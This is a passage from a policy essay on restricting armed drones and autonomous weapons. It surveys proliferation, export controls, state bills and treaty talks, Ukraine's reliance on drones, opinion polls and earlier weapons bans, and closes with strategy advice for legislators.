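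An article from the Oxford Martin School cited Syria as a counterexample to the claim that drones make war more likely, because the United States had avoided intervening in the civil war there despite its large drone fleet. The example became less convincing in September 2014, when American forces began bombing Islamic State in Syria. However, they used crewed aircraft as well as drones, so the campaign is weak evidence for either side.

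Drones made it easier for the United States to keep up a long series of small attacks in countries where it did not want to send soldiers. There is much less evidence that they cause full-scale wars, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than campaigners usually make. A drone's endurance may matter as much as its pilot's safety, because a crew that can watch a house all day will find more chances to strike. If so, the Berlin limit on endurance would address the problem more directly than a ban on remote control.

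### Dozens of countries and many armed groups

In 2017 more than 30 countries had or were developing armed drones, according to the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017). Altmann put the number that already had them in 2024 at about 40. Both figures probably refer mainly to larger aircraft. Almost any army could have an armed drone within a day if a quadcopter carrying a grenade counts as one.

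Armed groups are even harder to count. The drone ban campaign's 2023 statement names a dozen non-state users, including Islamic State, Hezbollah, the Houthis and Mexican drug cartels, and mentions militias in several other countries. The campaign has a reason to list many groups and doesn't give evidence for each one. But armed groups can buy small drones in shops, so the true number is probably higher.

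Most of the recorded trade in military drones now supplies the war between Russia and Ukraine. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran's went to Russia*, reported that the United States and Iran accounted for 86% of military drone exports in figures from the research institute SIPRI. The MTCR's strict category would have stopped little of this. As of September 2025 the United States was not supplying Ukraine with large drones, because it feared Russia might capture their technology. Iran's Shahed flies more than 1,000 kilometres but carries only about 50 kilograms of explosive, and Iran is not an MTCR member anyway.

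Controls on parts may reach further. On October 19, 2026, China announced tighter rules on some drone exports, including autopilots, certain engines and long-endurance aircraft. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reported that the rules would take effect on November 18. *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reported that they cover components Russia uses in its Shahed-type drones and that Ukraine welcomed them. The rules apply whether a person or a program will steer the drone. But China can grant licences at its discretion, and Russia may find other suppliers. A first-person-view drone usually flies for less than half an hour, so a three-hour threshold for complete aircraft would not cover it.

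A treaty banning all armed drones would be hard to enforce, because armed groups can't sign it and farm and camera drones use the same parts. Governments that face such groups would be reluctant to disarm first. A treaty limiting only large armed drones is more realistic, because few companies can build them and inspectors could find the runways, hangars and trained crews they need. Limits on their number and endurance would have affected the strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which depended on Predators and Reapers, but would barely affect the fighting in Ukraine, where small drones cause most of the deaths.

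## Winning enough votes

Several of the failed or stalled American bills on armed robots met almost no opposition in floor votes. Connecticut's 2015 bill passed the state Senate 36–0, California's 2024 bill passed both chambers unanimously, and H.5444 passed the Massachusetts House 155–1.

People who follow efforts to pass these laws usually blame failures on powerful users of the machines, disputes over exemptions, rules that let one objector block a proposal, or the lack of a shocking event. The table lists eleven proposals that can be used to test these explanations.

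| Proposal | Machine covered | Who or what is exempt | Main opponents | Decision rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bans on internet hunting, 2005–08 | Guns fired at animals over the internet | Hunting in person | Almost nobody | Usually a majority in each state | 40 states had bans by 2008 |
| Section 363, 2018 | Armed civilian drones | Operators with FAA permission | No prominent opponent | Majority in Congress, president's signature | Law |
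| Massachusetts H.5444, 2026 | Armed robots of both kinds | Military, its contractors, some police tasks | One representative | Majority in both chambers, governor's signature | Passed the House, no Senate vote |
| California, 2024 | Armed robots | Some police tasks, too few for the governor | The governor | Majority in both chambers, governor's signature | Vetoed |
| Connecticut HB 7260, 2017 | Armed drones | Police, in the rewritten version | ACLU and NAACP | Majority, first in committees | Died in committee |
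| New York City Int. 2240-A, 2021 | Police robots | Nobody | No vote to show them | Majority of the council | Lapsed |
| San Francisco, December 2022 | Police robots used to kill | Other police uses | The police, who wanted to keep the option | Majority of the board | Adopted |
| Germany, 2018–22 | Missiles for remotely piloted drones | Unarmed drones | Supporters of arming them | Majority of the budget committee | Drones stayed unarmed until 2022 |
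| US Senate, section 1647, 2026 | Autonomous weapons that use AI | Remote-controlled weapons | No clear opponent of this section | 60 votes to open debate, then a majority | Unfinished |
| Geneva protocol | Autonomous weapons | Remote-controlled weapons | Russia and the United States | Consensus | Two more years of drafting |
| Treaty against armed drones, 2023 | All armed drones | Nobody | Never put to governments | Majority of the UN General Assembly | No vote |

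### Machines that somebody already relies on

A weapon is hard to ban when an army depends on it, and Ukraine's army depends on drones more than on any other weapon. Its defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January 1 and October 25, 2026, or about 1,000 a day, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). Small explosive drones cause around 80% of all battlefield casualties, according to the Kyiv Independent. First-person-view drones alone cause 60% of Russian losses, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). The 95% that Thomas reported is a share of strikes, not casualties.

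These figures all come from Ukrainian officials or media, and none separates piloted drones from autonomous ones. But people still choose most of the targets, so a ban on remote control would take away most of Ukraine's firepower.

Ukraine planned to build seven million military drones in 2026, up from at least four million in 2025 and 800,000 in 2023, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Russia planned 7.3 million first-person-view drones, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief in Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*. He also said that drones handle more than 60% of battlefield logistics tasks, including evacuating the wounded. If a ban also limited unarmed drones to stop armies stockpiling them, more people would therefore die because fewer drones would be available for work such as evacuation.

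Dependence on a technology explains why the Geneva talks leave out remote-controlled weapons. It also explains why the bans on internet hunting passed so easily, since only one small business used the technology. Germany fits this explanation too, because its army had no armed drones to give up.

The dependence explanation fits the United States less well. American factories make only about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a figure quoted by Euromaidan Press, yet none of the main bills in Congress would restrict remote control. The Pentagon may care more about the drones it expects to need than about those it has. San Francisco is another partial exception, because the police wanted to keep the option of using lethal robots and lost. But they had never used that option, so it was easier to give up than something they used regularly. Dependence cannot explain the delay in Massachusetts,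 because hardly any civilians rely on armed robots.

### Why robot makers support a ban

The robotics industry supports the civilian ban in Massachusetts that would regulate it. *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots* (Wessling, 2025) reports that Boston Dynamics and two industry groups, MassRobotics and the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), testified for the Senate version in July 2025. Boston Dynamics' lawyer, Kelly Peterson, mentioned online videos of people mounting machine guns on robot dogs.

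Boston Dynamics has said it is interested in a ban because makeshift weapons on general-purpose robots "threaten public trust and acceptance" of a technology that it wants to sell to factories and police forces. The company would lose almost nothing under a ban, because it already forbids customers to arm its robots. A law would also bind competitors that have not promised to do the same, and would let the company turn to prosecutors, as well as its own contract lawyers, when a customer breaks the rule.

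AUVSI's support depends on the exemptions. In a statement published by the ACLU of Massachusetts, its chief advocacy officer praised the bill for "preserving the proper carveouts" for the Defense Department and police. The association represents companies that sell drones to armed forces, so it would probably oppose a bill without the military exemption. Its support for this bill is not evidence that industry would accept limits on military robots.

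The companies first endorsed a milder bill. The version the ACLU described carried fines of $5,000 to $25,000, while H.5444 carries a mandatory prison term. Nobody has reported that the bill lost its allies because of the change, but a sponsor who raises the penalties after winning endorsements should ask the endorsers to confirm their support.

### Quarrels over exemptions

Two bills have failed over their exemptions for police. Connecticut's 2017 bill gave police so much freedom that the ACLU turned against it, while California's 2024 bill gave them less than the governor would accept. In North Dakota, the sponsor got a law passed in 2015 by accepting a ban on lethal weapons only.

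Disputes over the police sometimes help the side that wants more rules. In San Francisco, the supervisors' decision to allow lethal robots caused an outcry, and POLICE Magazine attributed its reversal to pressure from activists. California law required the supervisors to approve the police policy, so doing nothing would have left the police without an approved policy, whereas in Connecticut it left them free to arm drones. When state law requires approval before police buy a machine, the machine's supporters need the votes, rather than its opponents.

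Military exemptions have caused much less trouble. None of the reported disputes over the state bills was about exempting the armed forces. In Geneva, excluding remote-controlled weapons and terminal guidance made the definition easier to accept, but it did not persuade Russia.

### One objector, or nobody in a hurry

The consensus rule in Geneva lets any government block a treaty, and Russia blocked even the agenda in November 2026. But a government still needs a reason to block one. In 1995, states agreed to ban blinding lasers under the same convention and the same rule.

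Majority voting has not been enough to get the American bills passed. Connecticut's bills of 2015 and 2016 and New York City's bill all ran out of time, and H.5444 will probably do so too in January 2027, without any senator having voted against it.

Lack of urgency explains these cases better than any of the four usual explanations. Legislatures have far more bills than they have time to consider, and a ban on machines that few people own is easy to postpone. Opponents don't need to win an argument if the bill never reaches the floor. Supporters can reduce this risk by filing early and finding a sponsor in the second chamber before the first one votes.

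### Events that frighten people

A shocking event can create urgency, but the number of deaths poorly predicts whether new rules follow. Live-Shot, the internet hunting site, harmed no person and led to bans in forty states. Dallas police used a robot to kill a man in 2016, but no national rule on armed police robots followed. Four months after the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026, governments still could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

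Live-Shot was easy to ban because it was strange and had no powerful defenders. Many people thought the Dallas police had acted reasonably, and Russia could veto a response to its own strike. An event seems to help a ban pass most when the machine's users have little power or its use looks indefensible.

Attention also fades quickly. New York City's bill lost momentum once the police had returned their robot dog, whereas San Francisco's supervisors voted again after only a week, while the protests were still recent. Sponsors cannot plan the events that draw attention, but they can have a finished text ready when one happens.

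### What the public wants

In December 2018, an Ipsos poll found that 61% of people polled in 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for the poll. Amnesty International noted that majorities were opposed even in Russia (59%) and the United States (52%), whose governments had just refused to support treaty negotiations.

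Ipsos repeated the survey two years later with nearly the same result. Two-thirds of opponents said autonomous weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). That objection does not apply to drones that a person controls remotely.

Newer polls show similar attitudes, though the answers depend on the question:

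- In August 2025, 74% of Americans wanted their government to work for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, down from 81% in 2024, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- In a February 2026 poll published by ITIF (2026), 49% of Americans would research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, and 21% would deploy them.
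- In March 2026, 73% of Americans supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force by an AI-powered system, according to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). An advocacy group commissioned this poll.

The requirement in the March poll is stricter than the main proposals in Congress, none of which would require a person to approve every lethal strike. The position Americans preferred in February would be hard to turn into law, because an army that has finished researching a targeting program can install it in minutes.

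Support for restraint drops when people think about rivals. In a Gallup survey reported in Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other countries developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted that American defence officials describe the competition with China in the same way.

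This is consistent with the 74% support for a treaty, since someone can sensibly want the weapons if China has them but prefer that no country does. Respondents in that survey had read the argument that a ban could give enemies an advantage, and most found the case against a treaty convincing before they decided in favour of one. The argument about enemies applies much more strongly to a law that binds only one country's army than to a treaty, which would at least be meant to bind rivals too.

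Gallup asked about a hypothetical situation but did not run an experiment. Researchers who did have argued about which situations to test. In 2015 the political scientist Michael Horowitz surveyed Americans, varying whether the weapons would protect troops or attack enemies and whether they were more effective than the alternatives. Charli Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had left out civilian deaths and malfunctions. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that a question asked without context mixes opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons, since a person who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

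Later experiments support Carpenter's point that errors matter. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, gave people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. This information affected support similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes depend heavily on whether people think autonomous weapons make more mistakes than human-operated ones. Campaigners who rely on the argument about errors may lose support if the software becomes more accurate than pilots.

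The moral argument wins steadier support, but against fewer weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, even though the question described a defensive system. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were more likely to reject that use, but their overall views on the six uses hardly differed from other people's. A sponsor should therefore not expect the slogan "stop killer robots" to win votes for limits on software that recommends targets.

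None of these recent polls included a question about restricting remote-controlled weapons. The closest is a much older survey, the Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015). 71% of respondents would not support their country using autonomous weapons over remote-controlled ones in a war, and 60% would rather be attacked by remote-controlled weapons. About 1,000 people chose to take the survey online, so they don't represent any country's population. Both questions also compared the two kinds of weapon, and a person who prefers one may still want to ban both.

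Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, explain why polls on drone strikes do not show what the public thinks of the weapons themselves. In 2012 the *Washington Post* and ABC News asked Americans about using drones "against terrorist suspects overseas", and the newspaper later reported that the public loved drones. Millar and Moon thought the answers showed only that people approved of killing terrorists. They also describe an earlier study in which people judged armed Predators on practical grounds, such as the safety of soldiers, but rejected autonomous ones on principle. Anyone proposing a law on remote-controlled weapons should commission a poll that asks about them directly.

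### Lasers, mines and cluster bombs

The ICRC cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, the campaigners' original model, to show that early bans can work. The protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but it also lets armies keep the lasers they valued for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even though these can damage eyes too.

The comparison has weakened as autonomous weapons have begun to appear, and it never suited remote-controlled drones. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* adds that lasers and mines were fairly easy to define, but autonomy is a feature that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

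The landmine treaty shows that governments can also ban a weapon that armies have used for decades. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and 122 countries signed it in December 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. Mines had maimed farmers and children long after wars ended, and many soldiers doubted that they were worth the harm. In 1996 fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, publicly supported a ban. Ukrainian commanders would probably not support a similar ban on drones.

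In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and by February 2026 all five had left. More than 150 countries remain, but the treaty lost members where war seemed most likely. Governments near Russia that won't give up mines are very unlikely to give up remote-controlled drones.

The 2008 convention on cluster munitions followed a similar route. After Israel scattered huge numbers of small bombs over southern Lebanon in 2006, the CCW's members would not agree that November to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks. A visible disaster did help here, partly because unexploded bombs kept killing civilians after the ceasefire. Lithuania left this treaty too, in March 2025.

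The cluster convention exempts munitions with fewer than ten heavy submunitions if each can detect and attack a single target and will disable itself if it fails. Germany could therefore keep its SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles by themselves. In 2008 negotiators treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safety feature. Negotiators of a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to decide whether to still allow that shell, and Germany would probably insist that they do.

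### Choices for a sponsor

A state legislator should exempt the armed forces, because federal law would probably override any limit on them and leaving out the exemption would turn defence companies against the bill for no practical gain. In a national law, the same exemption would exclude most of the world's armed robots. A sponsor who wants to restrict the army's remote-controlled weapons has a better chance with rules on how it keeps and uses them, such as a requirement to arm them by hand, than with a ban.

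Putting a ban inside a larger bill can overcome the lack of urgency. Section 363 became law as a small part of an aviation bill that passed the House 398–23 and the Senate 93–6, and presumably few members voted for the bill because of armed drones. But negotiators can also remove a small provision without anyone having to defend the decision, as happened to the Massachusetts ban in 2024. The best approach is to attach the ban to a bill that must pass while also advancing it as a separate bill.

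A civilian ban is more likely to pass if the police rules are in a separate bill. In Connecticut, the dispute over police drones also defeated the civilian ban. But a popular civilian ban can help pass police limits that would fail on their own, so supporters who care most about those limits may prefer to risk a combined bill. They should agree on the police exemption with police and civil liberties groups before filing it.

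Countries that want a treaty can wait for consensus or go ahead without the great powers. The treaties banning mines and cluster munitions show that a smaller group can act, and the withdrawals from them show which promises countries are likely to break. The group should choose weapons that its members would still do without if a neighbour attacked. Much of Europe might give up small autonomous weapons that target people, but Poland and Finland would not give up remote-controlled drones.
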